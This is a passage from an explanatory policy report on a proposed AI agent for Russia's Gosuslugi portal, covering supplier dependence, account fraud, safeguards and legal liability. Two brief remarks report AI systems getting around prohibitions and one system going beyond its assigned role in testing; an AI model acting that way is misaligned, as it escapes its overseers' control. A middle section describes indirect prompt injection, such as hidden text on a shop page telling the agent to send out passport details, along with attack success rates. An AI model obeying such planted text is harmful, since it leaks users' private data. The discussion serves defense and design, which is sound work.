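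A neutral state agent would probably still use a language model from one of the ecosystems, Yandex or Sber. The supplier could then influence the agent even without a contract to promote its services. A model trained on the supplier's product pages might describe the supplier's services more favorably or recognize their names more reliably. The supplier could also raise its prices once the agent depended on the model.

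The ministry could limit this by running the model on state servers, testing each new version before using it, and keeping a second supplier's model ready. It could also use the model only to interpret the request, and have ordinary software choose the policy with a published ranking formula.

Open models would help, because the ministry could run one without the supplier's ongoing permission. The AI Alliance, a Russian industry group, is relying on open source to give developers and businesses direct access to large Russian models, according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). Vedyakhin chairs the group's supervisory board and helps run Sber. A day earlier, in AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), the group had presented a "sovereign AI stack" as the response to a possible loss of access to Chinese models. Losing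 those models would leave the ministry with fewer alternatives to Sber and Yandex, and so less bargaining power.

Putin's proposal to let people choose between AI models in their operating systems is a different approach to dependence. Коммерсантъ reported it in one sentence, with no mention of a law or deadline. Russia has tried a similar approach with search engines. After a 2017 settlement with the antimonopoly service, Google had to offer Android users in Russia a choice of search engine, and Yandex's share of searches on those phones rose from under 40% to almost half in about a year. A choice screen can evidently change what people use, at least when a strong alternative exists.

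The agent's neutrality would depend largely on which parts of it people could choose. The model interprets requests and writes answers, but the surrounding software controls which shops the agent can search, how it ranks their offers and what it may do in the user's account. If Gosuslugi let people switch between GigaChat and a Yandex model but kept that software the same, any hidden preference for state-owned insurers in the software would remain.

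Letting users choose between agents would do more for neutrality. Gosuslugi would have to let approved outside agents file applications and appeals with the user's permission, on the same terms as its own agent. A driver who didn't trust the state's agent to contest a state fine could then use a different one, and someone tired of Alice's shopping suggestions could try the state's agent.

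## Protecting accounts that an agent can act through

An agent would make a stolen Gosuslugi account more dangerous, because the thief could use the agent too. In a warning carried by the radio station Govorit Moskva, the interior ministry said that someone who gets into an account can apply for a loan in the victim's name and order the income certificate to go with it. They can also claim the victim's tax refund and have it paid into their own bank account, obtain an electronic SIM card in the victim's name, or sell the data.

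A thief who gets into a Gosuslugi account currently has to know which certificate a lender wants, find each service and fill in each form. An agent could do all of this after one request, perhaps in a minute or two, so the victim would have less time to notice. The thief would also no longer need to understand Russian bureaucracy, because the agent's main purpose is to help people who don't.

### How people lose their accounts

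Many thieves get into accounts by deceiving the user. On 2 December 2026 Коммерсантъ reported an interior ministry warning about pages that imitate a hacked Gosuslugi account and tell the victim to contact a fake support service. The scam exploits people's fear of losing their account. The ministry says most calls and messages about a hacked account are fraudulent.

Account thieves usually want the one-time code that Gosuslugi sends to confirm a login. In December 2025 the digital development ministry began phasing out text-message codes for logins from mobile devices because more and more users were giving them to fraudsters, according to Interfax's *Russian Digital Development Ministry gradually disabling SMS verification for logging into Gosuslugi* (2025).

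Reused phone numbers can also give strangers access to an account. Mobile operators resell numbers that customers have stopped using. If the previous owner never removed the number from Gosuslugi, the new owner may receive the codes. A stranger would normally also need some of the previous owner's document details, but leaked databases contain many of these.

Access recovery is hard to secure because it has to work for people who have lost their password or phone. In the in-person method, described in an older memo from a state legal aid center, the user takes a passport and SNILS to a service center, where an employee checks them and sends a one-time password to the user's current phone or email. This is difficult for a thief in another city, but also for a villager who lives hours from the nearest center. If the ministry makes remote recovery too easy, thieves will use it to get around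 even a strong login.

### Thefts and losses

There doesn't seem to be a public national count of stolen Gosuslugi accounts. Police in Buryatia, a Siberian region of slightly under a million people, recorded 1,186 account break-ins in 2025, down 36.1% from 2024. These made up about a fifth of the region's recorded IT crime. The same rate across Russia would mean roughly 180,000 break-ins a year, but one region is a poor basis for a national estimate, and some victims never go to the police.

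Fraud in Buryatia rose by 15.5% in the same year, so at least some criminals probably moved to methods that don't require a Gosuslugi account.

National police figures, which cover all IT crime, show 252,900 cases in the first half of 2026, 31.9% fewer than a year earlier (Попов, 2026, *За полгода в РФ зарегистрировано наименьшее с начала СВО число IT-преступлений*). About 170,000 of the cases were thefts or fraud, down 25.6%.

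Russian bank customers reported losing 29.3 billion rubles to fraudulent transfers in 2025, 6.4% more than in 2024, according to Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, they reported 495,761 fraudulent transfers worth 7.4 billion rubles and got back only 5.7% of the money, according to Bank of Russia data. Individuals' losses that quarter were 10.2% lower than in the previous one, according to the bank's *Antifraud measures* (2026). These figures cover all bank fraud, and most of it may have nothing to do with Gosuslugi.

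The average stolen transfer was about 15,000 rubles, which could pass for an ordinary purchase. A limit on each payment would therefore do little to stop a thief who makes an agent send ten such payments, unless the daily total was also limited.

Official accounts emphasize the fall in recorded crime, but Kolomychenko (2026) argues in *Russia’s Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that the "sovereign" digital services the government promotes leave people vulnerable to leaks and fraud. Public concern also appears to be high. CNews reported in August 2026 that schemes involving Gosuslugi had become the most discussed kind of online fraud on Russian social media, though a heavily publicized scam can be widely discussed without having many victims.

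### The October instruction and the fraud buttons

On 6 October 2026 Prime Minister Mishustin told the digital development ministry to strengthen the protection of Gosuslugi accounts. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying the ministry should work out "additional conditions" for logging in or restoring access. He didn't say what the conditions should be or set a deadline.

In the same speech, Mishustin said that criminals were using AI more and that AI agents could now call up services, change records, start transactions and carry out cyberattacks, according to Vesti. An agent on Gosuslugi would need the first three abilities to be useful. Mishustin also called on the state and business to set limits on agents' powers and responsibility, RIA Novosti reported, but he didn't connect this with Shadaev's plan for the portal.

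Officials have presented a planned "red button" for people who suspect fraud. According to Российская газета, pressing it will send a signal through Antifrod, a state system launched in March 2026 that connects government bodies with banks and phone operators. These organizations will then freeze operations such as logins, password changes and money transfers. Antifrod is useful because neither a bank nor a phone operator can see on its own that a customer applying for a loan has spent the last hour on the phone with a stranger.

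Reports disagree about whether the button would alert the police and how long the freeze would last. Zamakhina wrote that it would alert law enforcement as well as the bank, but Российская газета had reported five days earlier that officials had dropped the police alert because procedural law doesn't allow people to report a crime by pressing a button. The government's staff also told the newspaper that the length of the freeze would depend on the operation, but Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko told Vesti on 15 October that everything would stay blocked until the user unblocked it. He planned to launch the button in November, though it isn't clear whether this happened.

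A "green button" will lift the restrictions, according to the news agency Prime. It should require a stronger identity check than the red one, or a thief who is already in the account could press it. The red button also needs to work outside the account, for instance by phone or at a bank, because a thief who changes the password locks the owner out. If Gosuslugi gets an agent, the red button should also stop the agent, including any tasks it has already started.

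### What protects accounts now

Users log in to Gosuslugi with a password and a second factor of their choice, such as a code from an authenticator app, biometrics or a code sent in the messenger MAX. In January 2026, 12 million users had the MAX code as additional protection, according to the Ministry of Justice of Tatarstan. That was about a tenth of the portal's users, and the number has probably grown since.

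A code sent through MAX doesn't depend on text messages, but a deceived user can read it out to a scammer just as easily. If people come to use MAX both to talk to the agent and to approve its actions, anyone who takes over a MAX account could give the agent an order and confirm it.

Biometrics are harder to hand over by accident, but a face or voice can't be replaced if a copy leaks. Mishustin warned in October that criminals were using AI to imitate people's voices and appearance, so a biometric check has to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Even a perfect check would not stop someone from logging in to their own account and then following a fraudster's instructions.

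Some newer measures address deception more directly. Gosuslugi no longer delivers its text-message code while the user is on a phone call, according to Российская газета's *Количество киберпреступлений в России снизилось на 120 тысяч* (2026). This is clever because it interrupts the call in which a fraudster would ask for the code, although the fraudster can call back.

Russians can also ban new loans in their own name. They had done so more than 30 million times by July 2026, and had banned new phone contracts almost 2 million times. Someone with a ban, or an agent acting for them, can't be tricked into borrowing on the spot. Waiting periods give some protection to borrowers without a ban. Since September 2025, lenders have had to wait four hours before paying out consumer loans of more than 50,000 rubles, and 48 hours for those above 200,000.

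Agents would make some existing fraud checks less useful. Ten applications in a minute look suspicious today because no person types that fast. Once millions of people have agents, that speed may be normal, and banks will need other signs of theft.

### Instructions hidden in text

An agent can also do harm without anyone stealing the account. To complete a task, it has to read emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and some of that text may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a seller's page could include an instruction to send the customer's passport details to a certain address, perhaps in tiny white letters that the customer never sees.

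This works because a language model receives the user's request and the seller's page as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the page only as information, but the model has to distinguish the page from the request each time, and sometimes it fails. A traditional program that reads a price from a database never interprets the contents as an instruction.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that an agent is especially dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. He called this the "lethal trifecta". An agent that only orders certificates from state registers would process little untrusted text. The "one button" for everyday needs would have all three, since it would process shop pages and strangers' messages while connected to a user's official records.

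Measurements from 2025 show that defenses have improved but still fail. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used only very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and 63% of the time with a hundred. Models have become much more capable since then, so current rates may well be lower. The effect of repeated attempts matters more for Gosuslugi than the exact percentages, because a criminal can try thousands of pages and only needs some of them to work.

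Defenses also tend to do worse when attackers study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. A ministry that tested its agent only against last year's attacks could get a reassuring result that reveals little about how the agent would handle attacks designed for it.

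Even a low failure rate could affect many people. If one in 10,000 of 120 million monthly requests involved a page with a hidden instruction, and 5% of those attacks worked, the agent would follow an attacker's instructions in 600 requests a month. The rates are made up, but they show why the ministry should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do.

### Limits built into the agent

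The safest approach is to put limits in ordinary software that the language model can't change. If a user permits the agent to pay traffic fines of up to 5,000 rubles, the payment system should reject any other payment, even if a hidden instruction causes the model to request it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests a more elaborate version called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of information and blocks forbidden uses of it. For example, a stranger's message could supply a delivery address but couldn't add a step that sends out a passport scan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, against 84% for the same kind of agent without this protection. The protection seems worth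 the extra failures for an agent with access to state records, though users would notice them.

A thief who controls the whole account can get around narrow permissions by granting the agent new ones. Granting a new permission should therefore require a stronger check than logging in. The third package of anti-fraud measures would add a register of people's data consents to Gosuslugi, and the ministry could list the agent's permissions there too.

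Serious actions need a fresh confirmation, preferably on a different device or in a separate app. The confirmation should cover one action with one amount and one recipient, so that a code for paying a 500-ruble fine can't approve a loan. Europe's payment rules already require something similar for online payments. The details on the confirmation screen should come from the system that will carry out the action, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may describe it wrongly.

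Asking the user to confirm an action works least well against the most common problem, which is a user who has been deceived. Someone who believes the caller is a police officer protecting their money will approve every screen. A delay helps more, because the victim may talk to a relative or calm down before the action is carried out. During the delay, the system should notify the user in more than one way, including through contact details that were on the account before the request.

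Logging an agent's actions and being able to reverse them limit the damage after something goes wrong. A useful log would show in plain language what the agent did, when, at whose request and with which records, and neither the agent nor someone logged in as the user should be able to delete entries. Nobody can reverse the leak of a passport scan, so actions that can't be undone, such as sending one, should have the strictest checks.

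### Selling a car

Suppose an owner tells the agent, "Sell my car for at least 900,000 rubles." A cautious design might handle the sale like this:

| Step | Main danger | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the sale | A thief gives the order | Strong identity check, notice to the owner's existing contacts |
| Post the ad | Price too low, private details in the text | Owner approves the ad, software enforces the minimum price |
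| Answer buyers | Hidden instructions in a message | The model reading messages can't open other records or send documents |
| Prepare the contract | Wrong car, buyer or price | Software copies the car's details from the register |
| Sign | Agent or thief signs for the owner | Owner reads and signs in Goskey after a fresh check |
| Take payment | Money goes to someone else | Owner fixes the bank account at the start, changes take a day |
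| Hand over the car | Buyer's payment is fake | Owner's bank confirms that the money has arrived |

If a buyer's message instructs the agent to cut the price to 300,000 rubles, the software rejects the new price. If it instructs the agent to use a different bank account, the request triggers a one-day delay and a notice to the owner. The model may still be tricked into writing the buyer a foolish reply, but that does the owner little harm.

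A thief who controls the account is harder to stop. The thief could start a new sale with a minimum price of 100,000 rubles and an accomplice as the buyer, but would have to pass the identity check at the start and later sign in Goskey. If the thief also has the owner's unlocked phone, both safeguards may fail, leaving only the delay and the notices to protect the owner. The owner could withdraw an ad in seconds, but might have to go to court to undo a signed contract, particularly if the buyer has already resold the car.

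These safeguards add perhaps ten minutes of checking for an honest owner, a small burden when most people sell a car only once every few years. But if a million people a year sold cars this way and one in a hundred had to change the bank account partway through, 10,000 honest sellers would wait an extra day, and some would lose a buyer.

The same checks would make the agent too tedious to use for groceries, where a small weekly limit and a list of approved shops would probably be enough. Delays can also cost money. A driver who asks the agent to pay a fine on the last day of the discount shouldn't have to wait until the next day. Older people without a smartphone would need another way to confirm, such as visiting a service center, but having to make that trip would make the agent much less useful.

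Users could set some of these limits themselves, provided that stricter limits took effect immediately and looser ones after a day. A pensioner could then forbid the agent to sell property or borrow money, and if a phone fraudster persuaded them to change this, the ban would stay in place for another day.

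## Legal limits on what an agent may do and who pays for its errors

In November, Shadaev called the regulation of AI agents a big question, according to РИА Новости. Rules for agents have to establish whose act it legally is when an agent files a form or buys something, and who bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake.

### Whose act it is

Russia's Civil Code defines a transaction as an act by citizens or organizations that creates, changes or ends their rights and duties. Software is neither a citizen nor an organization, so when an agent orders a sofa, the order would normally count as the act of the user who told it to buy one. Automatic payments already work this way. A customer who sets one up for an electricity bill is responsible for the payment, even though the bank's computer makes it.

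The Code also allows one person to act for another, usually with a power of attorney, and the result binds the person represented. A representative who exceeds their authority is personally bound by the deal unless the person represented approves it afterward. This rule doesn't work for software, because a program can't owe money. If a user sets a limit of 5,000 rubles and the agent spends 9,000, a court would have to decide whether the user, the company or agency that runs the agent, or the shop bears the loss. It might well side with the shop, which saw a valid account and couldn't have known about the limit.

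In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision has no force in Russia, but a Russian court would also have to look for a person or organization responsible for the software.

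Russian law does not yet treat AI agents as parties to deals, though politicians sometimes talk as if they were. According to the parliamentary newspaper, Artem Sheikin, a senior member of the upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, said in September that AI was becoming a full economic subject. That may be a fair description of AI's role in the economy.

Since October 2019, the Civil Code has allowed the parties to a contract to agree that software will carry out their obligations when certain conditions arise, without a further order from either of them. An insurer could use this to pay travelers automatically when a flight is late. The rule covers carrying out a deal that people have already made, so it is much less helpful for an agent that chooses the deal.

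### Signing and filing for someone

The electronic signature law, No. 63-FZ of 2011, recognizes three kinds of signature:

- A simple signature uses a code or password to show who signed. Gosuslugi users sign most applications this way, by submitting them while logged in.
- An enhanced unqualified signature is the simpler of the two cryptographic kinds that Goskey issues. It replaces a handwritten signature where a law or an agreement between the parties allows this.
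- An enhanced qualified signature also requires a certificate from an accredited center. It equals a handwritten signature unless the law demands paper.

The law requires tools that create enhanced signatures, such as Goskey, to show the signer the document and to sign only after the signer confirms. It exempts systems that sign automatically, which organizations use for tasks such as issuing certificates in bulk. Applying this exemption to an agent that sells someone's car would be hard to justify.

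The law on state services, No. 210-FZ, lets people apply for services themselves or through an authorized representative. An AI agent can't be the representative, but it can help the applicant. If a user reads a finished application and types "file it", a court could reasonably treat the submission as the user's own. A court would have less reason to do so if the agent files an application in June under a general permission given in January, because the user may not know that the application exists.

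The table gives a rough reading of what an agent on Gosuslugi could do under these rules.

| Action | What the law looks for | Could an agent do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an application | Lawful access to the data | Yes |
| File it after the user approves the text | The user's simple signature | Probably |
| File it under an old general permission | The same | Doubtful |
| Pay a fine within a preset limit | The account holder's payment order | Yes, much like an automatic payment |
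| Order goods from a shop | A reliable sign of who wants the deal | Probably, and the user would be bound |
| Sign a contract in Goskey | The user sees the document and confirms | Not alone |
| Hold a power of attorney | A person or organization | No |

An agent could therefore already do a fair amount if the user approves each important step. It could probably issue an income certificate in Russia, as Diia.AI does in Ukraine, without any change to these laws. The main gap is in decisions the agent would make while the user is busy elsewhere, which would make it much more useful than a form.

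Parliament could fill part of the gap by adapting the machine-readable power of attorney, an electronic file that Russian companies already use to show what an employee may sign for them and until when. A new law could let users give one to the agent's operator and treat the agent as the operator's tool. On Gosuslugi the operator would be the digital development ministry, so a state body would represent citizens in their dealings with the state. The Civil Code generally forbids representatives to make deals with themselves on behalf of the person they represent. A benefit application isn't such a deal, but it would raise the same conflict of interest that the ban is meant to prevent.

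### What Putin asked for

President Putin raised several of these problems at AI Journey on 26 November, the day before Shadaev spoke. According to Vesti, he said Russia should define which steps AI cannot take "without human control and participation". He also wanted mechanisms for making and carrying out deals with the help of AI. He said neural networks were becoming smarter and more cunning and were even trying to get around some prohibitions. But he wanted to avoid excessive bans, according to Открытые системы.

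The reports don't list which steps would need a human. Such a list would be hard to write because the same action can be trivial for one person and serious for another. Moving 20,000 rubles between accounts may be routine for a business owner, but that sum may be a month's income for a pensioner.

A list in law would do more than the confirmation screens that protect accounts, because it could decide whether a deal is valid. If the law said that a loan binds borrowers only when they personally confirm it, a bank that lent on an agent's confirmation alone could lose its right to interest. The bank would then have a strong reason to check that the borrower had confirmed. If confirmation were only a setting in the app, the bank could argue that any failure was between the user and the agent's operator.

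Putin proposed liability insurance against errors for both the developer and the service that uses the AI system, Коммерсантъ reported. Such insurance pays a victim only if the insured party is liable. If the law leaves the loss with the user, the developer's policy pays nothing. The liability rules therefore have to be set before the insurance is introduced, or at least at the same time.

The price of insurance would depend on error rates that nobody has published. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong and the average loss was 60,000 rubles, the expected cost would be only 6 rubles per claim. Many errors happening at once would be harder to insure. If a faulty update caused errors in 1% of 500,000 claims in a month, the losses would come to 300 million rubles. Insurers would probably limit how much they pay for a single event, so someone else would have to cover the rest.

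Insurance suits a company's shopping agent better than an agent on Gosuslugi. A small developer could go bankrupt after a serious error, but the treasury can pay damages without insurance. A citizen harmed by a state agent would benefit more from a clear right to compensation and a quick way to claim it.

Russia already requires companies that test AI under relaxed rules to insure their liability for harm to people's lives, health or property. The requirement comes from a 2024 amendment to the law on experimental legal regimes, which also provides for a commission to investigate when harm occurs. Putin's proposal would extend a similar idea to ordinary use of AI.

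He asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI alliance to agree on rules and propose them to the government. These groups know how agents work and where deals go wrong, but many of them would have to pay for mistakes. Sber belongs to several of the groups, and Kommersant's list includes no consumer organization. An industry draft might handle technical matters well, such as how a shop recognizes an agent, but require too little compensation from operators.

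### The AI law of 2026

Russia adopted its first federal law on AI in summer 2026. The government sent the bill to the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June. Российская газета quoted Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko as saying that the bill was a starting point for the legal regulation of AI and that its main task was to introduce a basic definition and support domestic technology. Deputies passed it in all three readings within two days in July, according to CNews. The law was to take effect on 1 September, and some provisions on 1 March 2027.

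By late November the bill had become Federal Law No. 243-FZ, and the digital development ministry had put a package of secondary rules out for public discussion. CNews reported on the package on 27 November, about three hours before the first report of Shadaev's remark about a national agent. As of late 2026, Russia has an AI law, though many of the details are still in draft.

The law mainly covers large foundation models. According to the Moskva news agency, the version at first reading defined them as programs with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that can be used for many different tasks. It also made the digital development ministry the authorized body for AI and allowed other federal laws or presidential acts to set special terms for using such models in public administration. CNews also mentions labels for AI content on social networks and the training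 of models on copyrighted works.

The draft secondary rules would affect which model Gosuslugi could use. A "sovereign" model would have to be fully Russian, while a "national" model could build on foreign open models and components if a Russian organization created it and trained it in Russia. Allowing national models on the portal would give the ministry more models to choose from.

None of this decides who is bound by an agent's purchase. A foundation model is only one part of an agent, and the software around it can just as easily cause a mistake. The clearest sign that the law left the question open is that Putin, Shadaev and the economy ministry were all still calling for rules on agents in November, almost three months after the law was due to apply.

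Sheikin made a similar point on 29 September. The parliamentary newspaper reported that he listed four unresolved matters: the legal force of agents' deals, the limits of their autonomy, liability for what they do, and requirements for safety and certification. He referred to a July incident in which an OpenAI system went beyond its assigned role during testing. He said people and companies find it hard to foresee the legal consequences of decisions they delegate to an algorithm. The reports of his remarks do not mention a bill of his own.

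### The draft strategy to 2036

The economy ministry has the most specific plan for deals made by agents. The plan appears in a draft national strategy for digital platforms, which covers 16 economic sectors and runs to 2036, according to Kulikova's *Минэк подготовил стратегию развития цифровых платформ до 2036 года*. Earlier in November, BFM.ru's *Минэкономразвития включило агентную экономику в проект стратегии до 2036 года* reported that the ministry had listed the agent economy as a separate challenge. First Deputy Minister Maxim Kolesnikov told BFM.ru that the risks required regulation, but that regulation shouldn't hold the technology back.

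Under the draft, a user could delegate tasks to an agent, such as finding and buying goods on a marketplace. The government would set rules for identifying the program, its operator and the person it acts for, Коммерсантъ reported. It would also divide responsibility for any damage. The subtitle of the Ведомости article said the government still has to decide who will compensate for damage caused by digital assistants.

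Much of the regulation of agents' limits and liability depends on identification. A shop that receives an order from an unknown program can't tell whether the program is acting for a real customer. If the order names the agent, its operator and the customer, the shop knows whom to ask for payment and the customer knows whom to sue. Gosuslugi's confirmed accounts would help with this identification.

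The marketplace example shows that the ministry is thinking mainly about private deals. Rules for marketplace purchases wouldn't necessarily cover a benefit claim, which an agency decides under public law. Even after the government approves the strategy, which has ten years to run, someone has to write the rules.

Yandex is helping to develop the strategy. Vedomosti, as cited by Kommersant, wrote that Yandex and Sber could gain the most because of their ecosystems. The online sellers' letter to Mishustin also asked the government to set the limits of agents' powers and divide liability between the parties, according to Vesti.

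The economy minister, Reshetnikov, mainly hopes for higher productivity. At AI Journey he said that the technology was well ahead of people's ability to understand and use it. Коммерсантъ cited expert estimates that AI, including agents, will raise productivity worldwide by 0.38–0.49% a year over the next decade. The total gain of about 4–5% would be useful, but not urgent enough to justify skipping the legal work.

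### A benefit claim with the wrong income

An example with invented figures shows how today's rules would divide the loss from an error in a benefit claim. A couple with one child ask the agent to claim the monthly allowance for low-income families. The mother earns 20,000 rubles a month. The father types that he gets 60,000 rubles from an employer abroad. He means each month, but the agent enters it as his income for the whole year.

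The family's true income is 80,000 rubles a month, or about 26,700 per person. With the father's pay entered as 5,000 a month, it appears to be about 8,300 per person, which is below the regional threshold of 18,000, so the family looks eligible when it isn't. The Social Fund pays 15,000 rubles a month for eight months, then finds the mistake and asks for 120,000 rubles back.

**The user.** The application carried the father's signature, so the Fund would naturally turn to him first. But the law on benefits for families with children lets the Fund recover an overpayment from the recipient only if he was at fault, for example by knowingly giving false information or hiding relevant facts. The Civil Code similarly lets people keep mistaken payments that they live on, unless they acted in bad faith or the payer made a counting error, which courts have generally interpreted narrowly as a mistake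 in arithmetic.

The father therefore has a good chance of keeping the money, although the family was never entitled to it. The law presumes good faith, so the Fund would have to show that he knew the figure was wrong. His best evidence would be the chat in which he gave the right income. If the agent had shown him "60,000 a year" before filing and he had approved it, the Fund could argue that he should have noticed. That would weaken his position, although carelessness isn't the same as knowingly lying. He could also use the log to defend himself against an accusation of benefit fraud, which requires intent.

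The digital development ministry would run the agent that made the error. The Civil Code requires the treasury to pay for harm caused by unlawful acts of state bodies, and also has a general rule on compensation for harm. But it isn't clear that a program's error counts as an unlawful act, and if the family keeps the 120,000 rubles, it has little loss to be compensated for. Consumer law would probably not help much because it mainly covers businesses that sell goods and services, and Gosuslugi is free.

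The family has no contract with Yandex, Sber or whoever supplied the model. The ministry does, and could bring a claim if the model fell short of the agreed standard. It would have to prove that the error came from the model misreading the sentence, not from the ministry's own software putting a correct answer in the wrong field. The contract could help by setting a maximum error rate and specifying who keeps the records needed to investigate.

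The Social Fund is the agency that decided to pay. If it ignored other data it had that contradicted the application, it is partly at fault, and the benefits law generally protects recipients from having to repay money lost through an agency's errors. If it had no such data, it did nothing wrong. Either way, the state would probably bear the loss, and officials would argue about whose budget it should come from.

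The opposite error is worse for the family. Suppose the family qualifies, but the agent enters the father's income twice and the Fund rejects the application. If the parents discover this after four months and payments start only from the date of a new application, they lose 60,000 rubles. The Fund decided correctly on the figures it received, so it can say that it owes nothing. The family would have to claim against the ministry for a faulty program, and the law is least clear on such claims.

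### How the family could appeal

The law on state services lets applicants complain to the agency before going to court, and the agency normally has 15 working days to answer. People generally have three months from learning of a violation to challenge an official decision in court. If the Fund sues for repayment instead, the family can defend itself and argue that it acted in good faith.

These procedures cover the agency's decision but don't give the family an easy way to complain about the agent, which belongs to a different ministry. A parent could spend weeks writing to the Fund before learning that it can't see the chat. It would be far better if one complaint reached both bodies and the portal attached the agent's log automatically. The Fund should also pause any repayment demand until someone has looked at the log.

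Australia's government made a similar error on a large scale. From 2015 its Robodebt program compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with yearly tax data, which software often spread evenly over the year. Like the agent in the example, the program confused income for different periods, so people who had worked for only part of the year received demands for money they didn't owe. But officials also put the burden of correcting the error on people who had done nothing wrong, many of whom had to find old payslips to prove they didn't owe the money. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth some 720 million Australian dollars.

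### Rules first or trials first

One argument for setting firm rules before launch is that someone who lets an agent act today can't be sure whether its deals are binding or who will pay for its mistakes, as Sheikin complained. Unlike companies, most Gosuslugi users don't have lawyers to ask. Rules would also help suppliers, who could price the risk once they knew how much of it they bore.

Sergei Golitsyn, who heads AI work at the Russian technology group T1, told Российская газета that self-regulation was possible but would take a long time to develop, whereas standards push companies toward agreement. Evgeny Osadchuk of the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed technology fund, wants common rules for identifying agents and their owners, limiting agents' powers, confirming important actions, auditing agents and settling disputes. He opposes a single all-purpose platform for every industry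 because the market would depend on its operator. He was discussing business systems, but the same concern would apply to a single national agent.

The economy ministry prefers to start with trials. Under the 2020 law on experimental legal regimes, the government can suspend or change certain rules for trial participants, normally for up to three years. Trials have an advantage over writing a full code now, because nobody knows which mistakes agents will make most often in Russian state services. A law written without that knowledge might require five confirmations for a harmless certificate but fail to cover an agent that misreads someone's income.

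A trial is useful only if it tests the right thing and is large enough to detect rare errors. Reshetnikov's example of small-scale procurement would test how an agent handles suppliers and prices when the customer is a public body with its own lawyers, but not how a family copes with a wrong benefit claim. If an agent completed 300 claims without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the ministry would need about 3,000 claims without an error.

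It is probably better to settle a few protections first and leave the rest to trials. Before the first real claim, participants should know that they won't have to repay money because of the agent's error, that they will receive any benefit they lose through such an error, and that a person will review their complaint. The trials could then be used to decide how often the agent should ask for confirmation, what records it should keep, and how the ministry and its supplier should share the cost.

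These promises would be cheap at a small scale. If 10,000 families took part, 1% of their claims went wrong and each error cost 120,000 rubles, the state would pay 12 million rubles. At the same error rate, covering a million families would cost 1.2 billion rubles, so the ministry would have a good financial reason to reduce errors before letting everyone in.
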